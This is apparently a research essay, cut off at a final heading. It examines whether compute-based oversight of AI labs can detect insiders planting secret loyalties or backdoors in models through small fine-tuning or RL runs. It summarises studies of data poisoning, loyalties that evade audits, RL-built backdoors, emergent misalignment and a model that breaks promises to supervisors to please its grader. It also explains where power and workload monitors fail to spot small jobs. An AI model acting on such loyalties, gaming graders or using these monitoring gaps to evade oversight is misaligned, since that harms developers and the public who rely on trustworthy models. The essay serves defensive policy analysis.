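# Can compute-based oversight of AI labs catch tampering done in small post-training runs?

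## How compute-based oversight works and what post-training changes

Compute-based oversight means supervising AI developers through the computing power they use. Most existing and proposed oversight of this kind targets training runs that use thousands of specialised chips for months. But changing whose interests an existing model serves may take only a small training run, which someone inside the company may be able to do on a small fraction of its hardware.

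### Compute, weights and the stages of training

In this field, compute means an amount of arithmetic, though people also use the word for the chips that do it. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second.

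Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. By the same arithmetic, 5,000 A100s running at top speed for three months would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, while eight running for two days would perform about 4 × 10^20, some 28,000 times less. Real jobs run below a chip's top speed, which lowers both totals without changing the ratio much.

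A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the model outputs for a given input. Training adjusts these weights. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights so that it predicts the next word better. For example, the adjustment might make "Paris" slightly more likely after "the capital of France is". All later training is called post-training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples; a bank might fine-tune a general model on ten thousand well-handled customer enquiries. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task such as a maths problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely, so nobody has to supply the ideal answer.

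Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a common setting, LoRA adds two thin grids with about 131,000 numbers in total, under 1% as many. This mostly saves memory, so the job needs fewer chips. It saves less computation because every example still has to run through the whole model.

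During inference, the chips compute an answer to a user's question without changing the model's weights. One answer takes very little compute, but the total for a popular model can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. So training is only one of many kinds of work that a big developer's chips do at once.

### Why regulators settled on training compute

A few earlier papers had suggested thresholds based on training compute, and Heim and Koessler made the detailed case for them. Their case rests on a chain of correlations. More training compute lowers a model's loss, meaning its error in predicting text, along fairly regular curves called scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, which tends to go with greater risk, partly because people can do more harm by misusing a more capable model and partly because more people come to rely on it. None of these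 links is exact, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

Compute is a worse proxy for risk than some alternatives, such as tests of dangerous capabilities, but it is more practical. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, whereas a capability test needs a model to test. A cloud provider can check it without seeing the data or the code. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold spares universities and start-ups. A 2024 estimate put the cost of a run of 10^25 operations at about $7 million and one of 10^26 at about $70 million. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because with a given algorithm, using less compute produces a weaker model.

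*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that large-scale training is detectable because it often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Governments can also withhold chips from a buyer far more easily than data or algorithms, and a few companies dominate key steps in making the chips.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. At the time, fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pretraining. The largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model, took about 14%. Re-measuring every fine-tuned version, many of them made by other companies, would have been a lot of work for a small correction. They knew that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and they proposed testing the improved model to account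 for this.

This seems reasonable for sorting models by capability, but it means that a later job can alter a model without changing its official compute figure. Counting all the compute would barely help, since adding the two-day job above to the three-month run raises the total by less than 0.004%.

### Three kinds of compute-based oversight

The phrase covers three rather different activities, and a small training job escapes each of them for a different reason.

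A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training compute, such as 10^25 FLOP, above which a developer must typically notify an authority, test the model, secure the weights and report serious incidents. The threshold selects which models or developers deserve a closer look but doesn't detect anything itself. Heim and Koessler wanted it to be only an "initial filter", with capability tests deciding which safeguards a model needs. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate inference, reports that all the threshold regimes it surveys count training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. A small post-training run adds too little to the compute counted under any of these regimes to matter.

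Monitoring is meant to detect training on the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe workload classification, in which external sensors record a chip's power draw or the traffic between servers, and an inspector infers from the pattern whether the chip is part of a large training run. The inspector does not need to read the developer's code, which may be among its most closely guarded secrets. But training and inference are hard to tell apart because both consist of the same basic arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pretraining and say that international agreements may later have to deal with post-training or inference. A classifier designed to detect large runs would not necessarily flag a run on eight chips.

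Under compute accounting, a data-centre operator keeps a register of what its chips did. A verifier confirms as much of the register as it can, for instance by re-running some of the work on computers that both sides trust. The operator then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a strict version in which the verified workloads add up to the total capacity of the data centres.

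The smaller the forbidden job, the more of a cluster's capacity the verifier must account for. Let *C* be the cluster's capacity over some period, *V* the part the verifier has confirmed, and *T* the size of the smallest forbidden job. Accounting rules out a violation only if *C* − *V* < *T*. A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips has a capacity of 900,000 chip-days over 90 days. Confirming 95% of that leaves 45,000 chip-days, which is far too few for the three-month run on 5,000 chips, since that run needs roughly 455,000. But the eight-chip, two-day job needs only 16, so the same remainder is enough to run it more than 2,800 times. To rule out even one job of that size, the verifier would have to confirm more than 99.998% of the capacity.

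In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that builds on compute accounting, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cover only "large-scale" use, meaning what thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months. They warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may struggle to tell a small violation from statistical noise. In an example very close to the tampering problem, their methods could check a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a small amount of compute would be enough to break the second rule. They see some merit in covering only large-scale use, since it keeps inspectors out of smaller clusters and home computers. They also think that security features inside chips, and taps on the network between chips, might extend verification to small-scale uses of frontier models.

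### Secret loyalties and backdoors

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately given it an undisclosed tendency to advance a particular actor's interests. This definition comes from *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues, which calls the actor the principal and gives a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as examples. The definition excludes a model whose published specification tells it to favour its maker, because that loyalty is open, and a model that picks up strange aims by accident, because it has no principal. Some real cases are hard to classify. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions, and xAI called the behaviour unintended.

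A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a coding model that inserts a security flaw whenever the prompt mentions a certain year. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the behaviour in advance. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that with a secret loyalty in the full sense, the attacker supplies a goal and the model works out when and how to serve it. This is harder for the model because it has to represent who its principal is (the person or group it serves) and what they want, recognise an opportunity, and judge whether acting would expose the loyalty.

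Kwon and colleagues describe the range between these extremes along two dimensions. Activation breadth is how widely the loyalty operates, from only in response to a single password or token up to a model that checks every interaction for an opportunity to act on it. Action breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do, from one fixed output up to whatever would best serve the principal. The two can vary independently. For example, a model might stay dormant until it sees a password and then use its own judgement.

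A loyalty that is broad on both counts is still a forecast. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judge in *AI Integrity* that current models lack the situational awareness and agency to scheme on someone's behalf, but may acquire them in the near future. They add that technically identical attacks could produce a crude backdoor or a sophisticated loyalty, depending on how capable the model is. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* predicts that a broad loyalty would need substantially more training data than a simple backdoor. Which view is right directly affects how small a tampering run can be.

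### Who the insiders are

Outsiders can try to poison pretraining by planting text on the public internet, though they cannot control whether a developer's filters let it through. Post-training mostly uses private data, so according to Banerjee and Aarne an attacker generally needs inside access to poison it. The insiders they consider include recruits of a foreign intelligence service and people motivated by ideology or a grievance. Junior researchers and engineers matter because they handle the training pipelines, data and weights every day and attract less attention than executives. Banerjee and Aarne also consider misaligned AI agents, because a model that helps build its successor would have opportunities to tamper with the successor's training.

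An engineer who runs an unauthorised job has to get past the employer's access controls and hide the job from its logs and reviewers, but an executive may be able to authorise the job. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can often override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need and may influence the internal review. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds that senior figures have a large say in how a company allocates its compute, and that a chief executive could demand unmonitored access on grounds of productivity or legal liability. It recommends security that holds up against senior executives too.

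Compute accounting starts from what the developer declares, so its reliability depends heavily on who did the tampering. If it was a rogue employee, the company has every reason to help the verifier, and its own records are good evidence. But a culprit who runs the company also controls the declaration, and may list the tampering job in the register as routine fine-tuning.

How likely such tampering is remains a matter of judgement. Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely, while Forethought thinks the greatest risk of secret loyalties comes from the leaders of AI projects. In April 2025, Forethought thought the technical work required would make it very difficult to slip a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, but expected this to become easier as AI systems took over AI research.

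### Capability and loyalty

A compute threshold is a proxy for what a model can do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above its threshold has "high impact capabilities", and it counts the compute used in activities meant to enhance capabilities. The familiar worry about evading thresholds is also about capability. For example, *Beyond Training* lists fine-tuning a smaller model until it performs like a frontier one, while keeping its training compute below the threshold, as one evasion technique.

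Tampering changes whom a model serves, but may leave it just as capable. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which turns it to the attacker's purposes. Benchmarks and performance monitoring detect sabotage fairly easily, but are much less effective at detecting subversion when the model still does its ordinary work well.

An experiment by Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, suggests that post-training can add a harmful behaviour while changing a model's ordinary output very little. Using LoRA, they fine-tuned three sizes of an open model, the largest with 32 billion weights, to encourage extreme and harmful acts in favour of one politician when a conversation met a narrow condition. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition and in at most 2.5% of those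 that did not. They also compared each altered model with its original on ordinary chats, using KL divergence, which measures how far two sets of predicted probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. It stayed below 0.006 nats. A value of 0.006 means roughly that the altered model gave the original's likely next words probabilities about 0.6% lower on average. Three further variants differed more, by up to 0.024 nats. The result is only suggestive, because KL divergence on everyday chat doesn't measure capability and these models are far smaller than frontier ones.

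A developer who uses less compute ends up with a weaker model, which is why Heim and Koessler could call compute hard to evade. That trade-off doesn't apply to someone who tampers with a finished frontier model, because the pretraining is already done, probably with compute well over the threshold. Any duties that apply to the model began with that pretraining, and they may or may not extend to a small training run that someone does months later.

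## Three views of what small training runs mean for compute-based oversight

If a two-day job on eight chips can change whose interests a frontier model serves, people could still disagree about what this means for compute-based oversight. On the security view, compute is the wrong thing to watch for tampering, and companies should rely on internal security and on audits of data and models instead. On the filter view, a compute threshold is only meant to pick out the developers who deserve attention, so missing tampering inside one of them is not a failure of the threshold. On the monitoring view, today's instruments are too coarse, and better ones could detect any training on the chips they cover.

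These views come mostly from work on either tampering or compute oversight, rarely both, so applying them to small tampering runs takes some inference.

### The better-known complaint about thresholds

Critics of compute thresholds have long raised post-training as a problem for judging capability, rather than for catching tampering. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter argued that compute was becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of a model's training compute. Then developers took up reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning and related methods to teach a model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. OpenAI's o1, which was probably built on GPT-4o, scored 77%,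 though it also spent longer on each question. Epoch AI guessed that the extra training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining.

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from the language-model developer Cohere, had already argued more broadly that more compute does not reliably make a model more capable, since an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 outperformed the 180-billion-weight Falcon. It also argued that capability is not a reliable guide to risk, which depends on the training data, the safety work and the setting in which people use the model as well. Cohere warned that developers might game a fixed threshold instead of reducing risk.

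These critics worry about models that a compute threshold misclassifies, such as one that took little compute to train but is as dangerous as a much larger one. Between them, Epoch AI and Cohere suggest revising the threshold, counting compute more carefully and testing models directly. These changes would do little about tampering, because it can leave a frontier model just as capable as before and still well over the threshold. To catch the eight-chip job by its own compute, a regulator would need a threshold of about 4 × 10^20 operations. That much computing costs about $280 at the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, so the rule would cover student projects.

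Some of the critics' arguments also apply to tampering. Epoch AI observed that some kinds of training change a model far more per operation than others, which is true of loyalty as well as capability. Cohere's point about data applies too, since two fine-tuning runs of exactly the same size could produce an honest assistant and a disloyal one, depending only on the examples. Epoch AI also complained that the rules often ignore compute spent on other models that help to train the one in question, for instance by writing its training data. This matters for tampering because, as Banerjee and Aarne warn, a compromised model could pass a secret loyalty to its successors through the synthetic data it produces.

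Finally, Epoch AI argued that tools such as web search can make a model more capable after training. Someone could also change a model's behavior without further training, for example by putting the trigger for an existing backdoor in its system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before each conversation.

Cohere's warning about gaming does not apply to tampering, because someone who tampers with a finished model has no reason to keep its official compute low.

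### The security view: watch the data and the weights

Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main way an attacker would get in, and an insider could do this by adding bad examples to a dataset the company is about to use in post-training. They also worry about model swaps, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model separately and then replaces the legitimate model's weights with the poisoned ones.

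Neither route necessarily looks unusual to someone monitoring the chips. If an insider poisons the data for a planned run, there is no extra run to detect, and the company performs the number of operations it declared. In a swap, the attacker may have trained the poisoned model on chips that no inspector covers, and then someone only has to replace a file inside the company. A company's compute records can therefore be complete and accurate even if its model has been tampered with. If tampering works through data and weights, and the compute behind it may be legitimate or located elsewhere, defenders should monitor the data and the weights.

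That conclusion about compute is an inference from the threat they describe. Banerjee and Aarne argue for other defences without discussing thresholds, and they mention compute budgets only to explain why they confine their proposals to frontier systems. They recommend four kinds of defence:

- Infrastructure security controls who can touch the weights and the data. A company might require several people to approve a release, for example, and check regularly that the weights serving customers match a recorded fingerprint of the approved version.
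- Data auditing means filtering out poisoned examples and recording where the rest came from.
- Model auditing examines the model itself, either by questioning it or by analysing its weights.
- AI control allows for the possibility that everything else has failed, and monitors and restricts what a possibly compromised model can do in use.

Forethought reaches a similar list from a different starting point. It imagines a chief executive who tells a workforce of AI systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Those models do the same to the generation after, until one ends up somewhere important, such as the military. Forethought wants developers to check for secret loyalties by auditing models, their training data and their training code. It also wants AI systems that do research to refuse to insert loyalties or help anyone get round security. Its summary of recommendations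 mentions compute only to say that developers should share information on how they use it. Forethought does not call compute irrelevant, and a list of every training job would help an auditor decide which data to ask for.

The security view's weak point is that a company's own staff would do much of the checking. Banerjee and Aarne call all four defences significantly underdeveloped. They want the US government to help, for instance by having intelligence agencies test the labs' security while private firms try to poison frontier models. But these drills only test whether the defences work when the company wants them to. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. It thinks that some, including government oversight, are beyond any one person's reach, and that others would be harder to remove once the company had implemented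 them efficiently and argued for them convincingly. That may be right, but it means that the security view depends on someone outside the company having real access, and compute thresholds are one way to decide which companies should have to grant it.

### The filter view: thresholds choose whom to watch

Regulators often use a crude number to decide where to look. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create. Nobody expects the user count to reveal whether a platform has broken the law. Heim and Koessler cite this rule as a precedent for compute thresholds, along with American pollution assessments that begin by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration.

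Heim and Koessler also argue that the cruder a metric is, the cheaper and more provisional the duties attached to it should be. They think crossing a compute threshold should give regulators insight into the risks and make the developer spend money on understanding them. Most other rules about AI, including liability and criminal law, should in their view not depend on compute at all. By that reasoning, a law against tampering with models would apply to an eight-chip job as it would to any other.

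Fine-tuning is hard to include in a compute threshold, partly because it uses little compute and is difficult to re-measure. Heim and Koessler also point out that scaling laws relate a model's performance to its pretraining compute. Nobody had comparable evidence for pretraining and fine-tuning compute combined, so they saw no empirical basis for a threshold on the total.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, also treat thresholds as a way to pre-select models for closer scrutiny, but they would count some fine-tuning. Writing about US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, they worried that a developer could keep a model just below the threshold and then improve it with a lot of fine-tuning. They proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because fine-tuning began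 to produce a statistically significant performance improvement, about 2%, at 14.4%. For a three-month run on 5,000 chips, 15% is more compute than 4,000 of the eight-chip jobs would use. The other loopholes they examine, such as training a small model to imitate a large one, are also ways to get more capability from less counted compute.

Many people reportedly believe that fine-tuning mostly adjusts how a model uses the abilities it already has, which is one reason they often see no need to oversee it. This view is reassuring about capability but much less so about loyalty, because someone who wants a capable model to favour a new principal may only need to adjust how it uses those abilities.

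Baker and colleagues give the most explicit defence of leaving small runs out. They want to spare small users, doubt that sampling could find small violations, and worry about secrecy. An inspector at an AI company is close to model weights, algorithms and customers' data, which a rival state might want to steal. An inspectorate that could identify every two-day job in a data centre would also learn a great deal about everybody's research. In earlier arms-control agreements, it was politically crucial that inspections did not leak such secrets. Baker and colleagues think confidential verification may be especially feasible for large-scale AI. They also fear that verification could hinder innovation and concentrate information and power, and they regard a narrow scope as one protection against government overreach.

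On the filter view, training compute is useful for identifying the few developers whose models are most worth tampering with. Using it to find small jobs as well would be intrusive and probably unreliable, so detecting tampering should be left to other duties that apply to developers above the compute threshold. Despite its criticisms, Epoch AI accepts that compute can still identify which models deserve scrutiny, and it suggests that regulators might place duties on organisations instead of individual models. That would suit the tampering problem well, since a duty on an organisation could cover a job that its staff run months after pretraining.

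Whether oversight catches tampering then depends on what those duties are. Heim and Koessler mainly propose capability evaluations and risk assessments, repeated periodically and for each new model family, but not for every minor variation. A tampered model could easily pass as a minor variation, and a capability evaluation would be unlikely to expose its loyalty. Unless the duties extend to things like data audits and checks on weights, regulators will have picked the right companies but required checks that are unlikely to find tampering. Baker and colleagues admit that their scope has a drawback, because frontier AI might be dangerous even when deployed on a small scale.

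### The monitoring view: build better instruments

In 2026, several researchers tried to work out what a chip is doing from its physical behaviour. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that the chip itself reports, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, to detect whether it is training a model. They expect training to be hard to hide because it requires extra computation. To learn from an example, a model first runs forwards to make a prediction and then backwards to work out how each weight should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much energy as running only the forward pass.

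Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found a more specific sign, a brief dip in power draw at the end of each training step, when the chip updates the weights. They expect memory speed rather than arithmetic to limit this stage. They measured the dip with a sensor clamped around the chip's power cables. A verifier could use its own sensor instead of relying on the chip's readings, which an operator can forge. To alter the current, the operator would have to change the work the chip is doing. The paper aims to let an outsider learn how a lab, or anyone else, is using its chips without trusting what it reports.

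These aims suggest an argument along the following lines:

1. Changing a model's weights has physical effects that inference lacks, and even a single chip shows some of them.
2. A verifier can measure these effects without seeing the model, the data or the code, and with an external sensor can do so without trusting the operator.
3. The verifier can therefore look for a kind of work instead of an amount of it, so a small training run on a covered chip need not escape just because it is small.

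The second premise also answers much of the worry about secrecy on the filter view, though probably not the worry about overreach.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, goes a step further by testing whether a workload is declared work instead of whether it is training. Operators would have to declare every kind of work they do. The verifier would record the electrical pattern of each kind, and anything that did not resemble the recordings would raise an alarm. The advantage is that nobody has to guess in advance how a cheat might disguise a training run, because the disguised run would have to look like a specific declared job, not merely unlike training. An alarm would start an investigation, as an anomaly does in a nuclear inspection, but it would not prove a violation, since the operator might have made an honest mistake or had a good reason.

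This is the most direct answer to the small-run problem, but none of these researchers set out to catch someone tampering with a finished model. Rahman and Tajdari call hidden training on a single chip "much less important" than hidden training on many. That priority is sensible if the danger is a secret frontier model, but it should be reversed if the danger is a small change to an existing one. Gargiulo and Kulp observe that LoRA leaves a shorter trace because it updates so few weights, and a tamperer might choose LoRA because it needs little compute. Rahman and Tajdari's method also depends on tamper-resistant hardware, which engineers have yet to build, to protect the readings.

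Small runs are harder to detect when power is measured for a whole data centre rather than for each chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used a simulation to test a single meter for a whole data centre, which would be much easier to install than a sensor on every chip. They designed the method to find one dominant training run and treated smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which together accounted for a tenth of the peak power, as background. They note that if a facility were allowed to fine-tune, the meter would also pick up the permitted jobs, and a verifier would struggle to tell how large each one was.

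Measuring total electricity does not solve this. The operator can change how much energy each operation uses by adjusting the number format or the chip's voltage, so the same power reading could reflect very different amounts of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated that power readings alone could fail to rule out hidden work exceeding the machine's entire normal capacity. Re-running the declared work, along with other restrictions, reduced the amount of hidden work that could not be ruled out to about 6% of capacity in the most favourable case. On a cluster of 10,000 chips over 90 days, 6% would still be enough for more than 3,000 eight-chip jobs.

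Better sensors might shrink these gaps, but they would not solve the more basic problem that frontier developers routinely and legitimately fine-tune their models. Kimpson's declared work consisted of inference and idle time, so any training counted as suspicious. At a real developer, fine-tuning would be declared work, and the verifier's recordings would include its pattern. Kimpson found that when an operator ran training while the verifier was making the recordings, the monitor could later miss hidden training without raising any alarm. It would presumably miss a tampering job that resembled the company's ordinary fine-tuning in much the same way.

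Even a perfect monitor would show only that a training run took place. To learn whether the run had been tampered with, someone would have to examine its data and the resulting model, which the security view already recommends. If an insider poisoned the data for a planned run, the monitor would record the run as planned and miss the tampering.

### Five questions of fact

The three views conflict less than they seem to. A regulator could use a compute threshold to choose which developers to oversee, monitoring to check that those developers list all their training jobs, and audits to examine the listed jobs. How much effort to put into each part depends mainly on five factual questions.

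1. **How much computation does tampering take?** If a broad secret loyalty needs a sizeable share of a developer's post-training compute, then compute accounting could notice it. If a few chips are enough for a couple of days, accounting would have to be almost perfect.
2. **What do laws and proposed agreements count, and what do they then require?** The filter view works only if the duties that follow a threshold apply to later changes to a model and cover its integrity as well as its capabilities.
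3. **Can hardware monitoring pick out a small training job?** The monitoring view needs it to work in a busy data centre, against an operator who is trying to hide the job, and with methods as light as LoRA.
4. **How much computing capacity goes unaccounted for?** Even an excellent monitor is useless on a chip that nobody has declared, and a tamperer needs very few chips.
5. **Do checks on data, weights and releases catch what compute monitoring misses?** The security view assumes that they can, including when the person responsible is senior enough to interfere with them.

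## How much computation tampering takes

Changing one narrow aspect of a finished model's behaviour takes very little computation, from minutes to a few days on a single data-centre chip. No published experiment has produced a broad, strategic loyalty, so the amount of computation needed for one is unknown. The narrow cases still show how much more computation a broad loyalty would have to take before compute-based oversight could detect it.

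### A rule of thumb and two examples

Researchers commonly estimate the compute for a training run as

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data, counting repeats. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass about four, which makes six. With LoRA, the chips can skip the part of the backward pass that works out how to change the original weights, which is roughly a third of the total. For LoRA, then, the rule gives an upper bound.

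The largest model that Lamerton and Roger made loyal to a politician had 32 billion weights. They trained it on 60,237 conversations, going through the set about 1.35 times. If the average conversation had 1,000 tokens, the run took about

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (60,237 × 1.35 × 1,000) ≈ 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the top speed of an NVIDIA H100, the run would take 11 GPU-hours, or 11 hours on one chip. The chip speed and conversation length are both assumptions, and the length may well be too low, since the conversations in Lamerton and Roger's tests averaged about ten turns.

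Frontier models are larger, but many use only some of their weights for each token, and the rule counts only those active weights. For a hypothetical model with 200 billion active weights, the same training would take about 10^20 FLOP, or 68 GPU-hours. Eight H100s could finish it in under nine hours. The two-day job on eight A100s, at about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, is about four times as much compute as this training would need.

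Laws and proposed agreements use thresholds that range from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. As fractions of these, the two runs are tiny:

| Threshold (FLOP) | 32 billion weights (1.6 × 10^19 FLOP) | 200 billion active weights (about 10^20 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 1/640 | 1/100 |
| 10^23 | 1/6,400 | 1/1,000 |
| 10^25 | 1/640,000 | 1/100,000 |
| 10^26 | 1/6,400,000 | 1/1,000,000 |

The compute needed is so far below the thresholds that errors in the assumptions hardly matter. If the conversations were five times longer and the chips ran at half the speed, the larger job would take 680 GPU-hours, or three and a half days on eight chips. Its compute would still be only a twentieth of the lowest threshold.

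### What this much training achieved

Lamerton and Roger gave the same training to their three models, which had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. Each model showed the loyalty in about 70% of the relevant test conversations. When a user held equally extreme views in favour of a different politician, the models showed it at most once in 100 conversations. Auditors failed to find the loyalty when they did not know which politician to ask about.

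The largest model was 21 times the size of the smallest but needed no more data to reach the same rate. This makes it reasonable to scale the estimate up by model size alone, as the 200-billion-parameter example does, although that example is six times the size of the largest model tested.

The loyalty was less dependable in unfamiliar conversations. When an automated auditor that knew both the politician and the condition tried to provoke it, the behaviour appeared in 40–50% of conversations, though each model was tested in only 20. These rates may overstate the effect of training, because the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time before any training. Lamerton and Roger think their method produced an especially narrow behaviour and that an attacker with more resources and better data could do better.

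A simple backdoor took far less computation. Lamerton and Roger trained the 7-billion-parameter model to respond to one fixed phrase with one fixed statement in the politician's favour. The backdoor began to work after about 640 examples and worked every time by 896. At 1,000 tokens each, 896 examples would take one chip about a minute and a half. But at around 1,000 examples the backdoor was not yet discreet, because the model also produced the statement in up to 21% of conversations without the phrase. That rate did not fall to 1% until 16,000 examples.

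The narrow loyalty took about 90 times as many examples as the first working version of the backdoor. Lamerton and Roger attribute this to the complexity of the behaviour. The ratio is one of the few clues to how much an even more complex loyalty might require.

### Tampering inside a run that was going to happen anyway

An insider who adds bad examples to a planned run needs almost no extra compute. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the amount of bad data required hardly depends on the size of the run. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

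One hundred poisoned documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. By the rule of thumb, pretraining that model took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Training on the poisoned documents took about 3 × 10^16 FLOP of that, or less than a minute and a half on one chip.

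Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples they needed changed little when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The result also held for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Lamerton and Roger's results are consistent with this. When they diluted their data to about 3% bad examples but kept the number of exposures to those examples roughly constant, the loyalty still appeared in 55.5% of the relevant conversations.

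As training runs grow, an insider needs to corrupt a smaller share of the data. But Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours: gibberish, a switch from English to German, and compliance with requests the model would normally refuse. They leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data, and the jump from 896 examples to some 60,000 in Lamerton and Roger's work suggests that it does.

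### Small reinforcement-learning runs

Recent experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can change a model's character without a long run, even though it gives the model less information than fine-tuning does. Fine-tuning provides example outputs to learn from, whereas reinforcement learning only scores the outputs the model produces.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, November 2026) reports two experiments on gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with about 20 billion weights. In the first, the researchers rewarded the model for answering harmful requests written in one particular style and penalised it for answering harmful requests written in other ways. After 60 steps of RL using LoRA, it gave harmful answers to 82% of the requests in that style, up from 8%. It still refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests, so the researchers had in effect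 built a backdoor. In the second experiment, RL on coding tasks that rewarded cheating raised the rate of cheating on one set of new tasks from 3% to 38%.

Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether earlier training in good character would protect a model. They first trained some copies on a written constitution that told them to avoid harm and never to game an evaluation. After 60 steps of tampering, these copies answered 60% of the harmful requests, compared with 82% for copies without that training, but by 120 steps they had nearly caught up. The earlier training therefore only delayed the change, and the attacker needed perhaps twice the compute. The researchers call their scenario somewhat unrealistic because the attacker must control the reward. That is a fair objection for an outsider, but an insider who helps run post-training might well have that control.

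RL takes more computation per example than fine-tuning, because the model has to write its attempts before anyone can score them. Suppose each of 60 steps used 1,000 attempts of 2,000 tokens, a batch size invented for illustration. For the model with 200 billion active weights, writing the attempts and training on them would take about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, twice as much as the fine-tuning example. The job would take more than twice as long, because chips work less efficiently when generating text, but it would still be of the same general size.

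Narrow training can also have broad effects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) used RL to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers in a single field, such as car maintenance or law. Training in many of these fields also led the model to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in one field had the same effect. RL gives the model only a score for each answer, which carries little information, so Wang and colleagues suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it internally.

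Training can change whose wishes a model follows even when nobody intends it to. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its capability training, before any safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader (the automated system that scores a model's answers) rewards. They then gave the copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

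A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the fine-tuning documents had taught it that the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 9% of the time when they had taught it that the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. The long capability run, a very large job, had the side effect of making o3 more inclined to side with its grader over its developers, but the fine-tuning alone produced the difference between 87% and 9%.

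These experiments make it hard to argue that changing a model's dispositions requires a large run, but they don't show that a small run can produce the particular disposition an attacker would want.

### How much more a broad loyalty would cost

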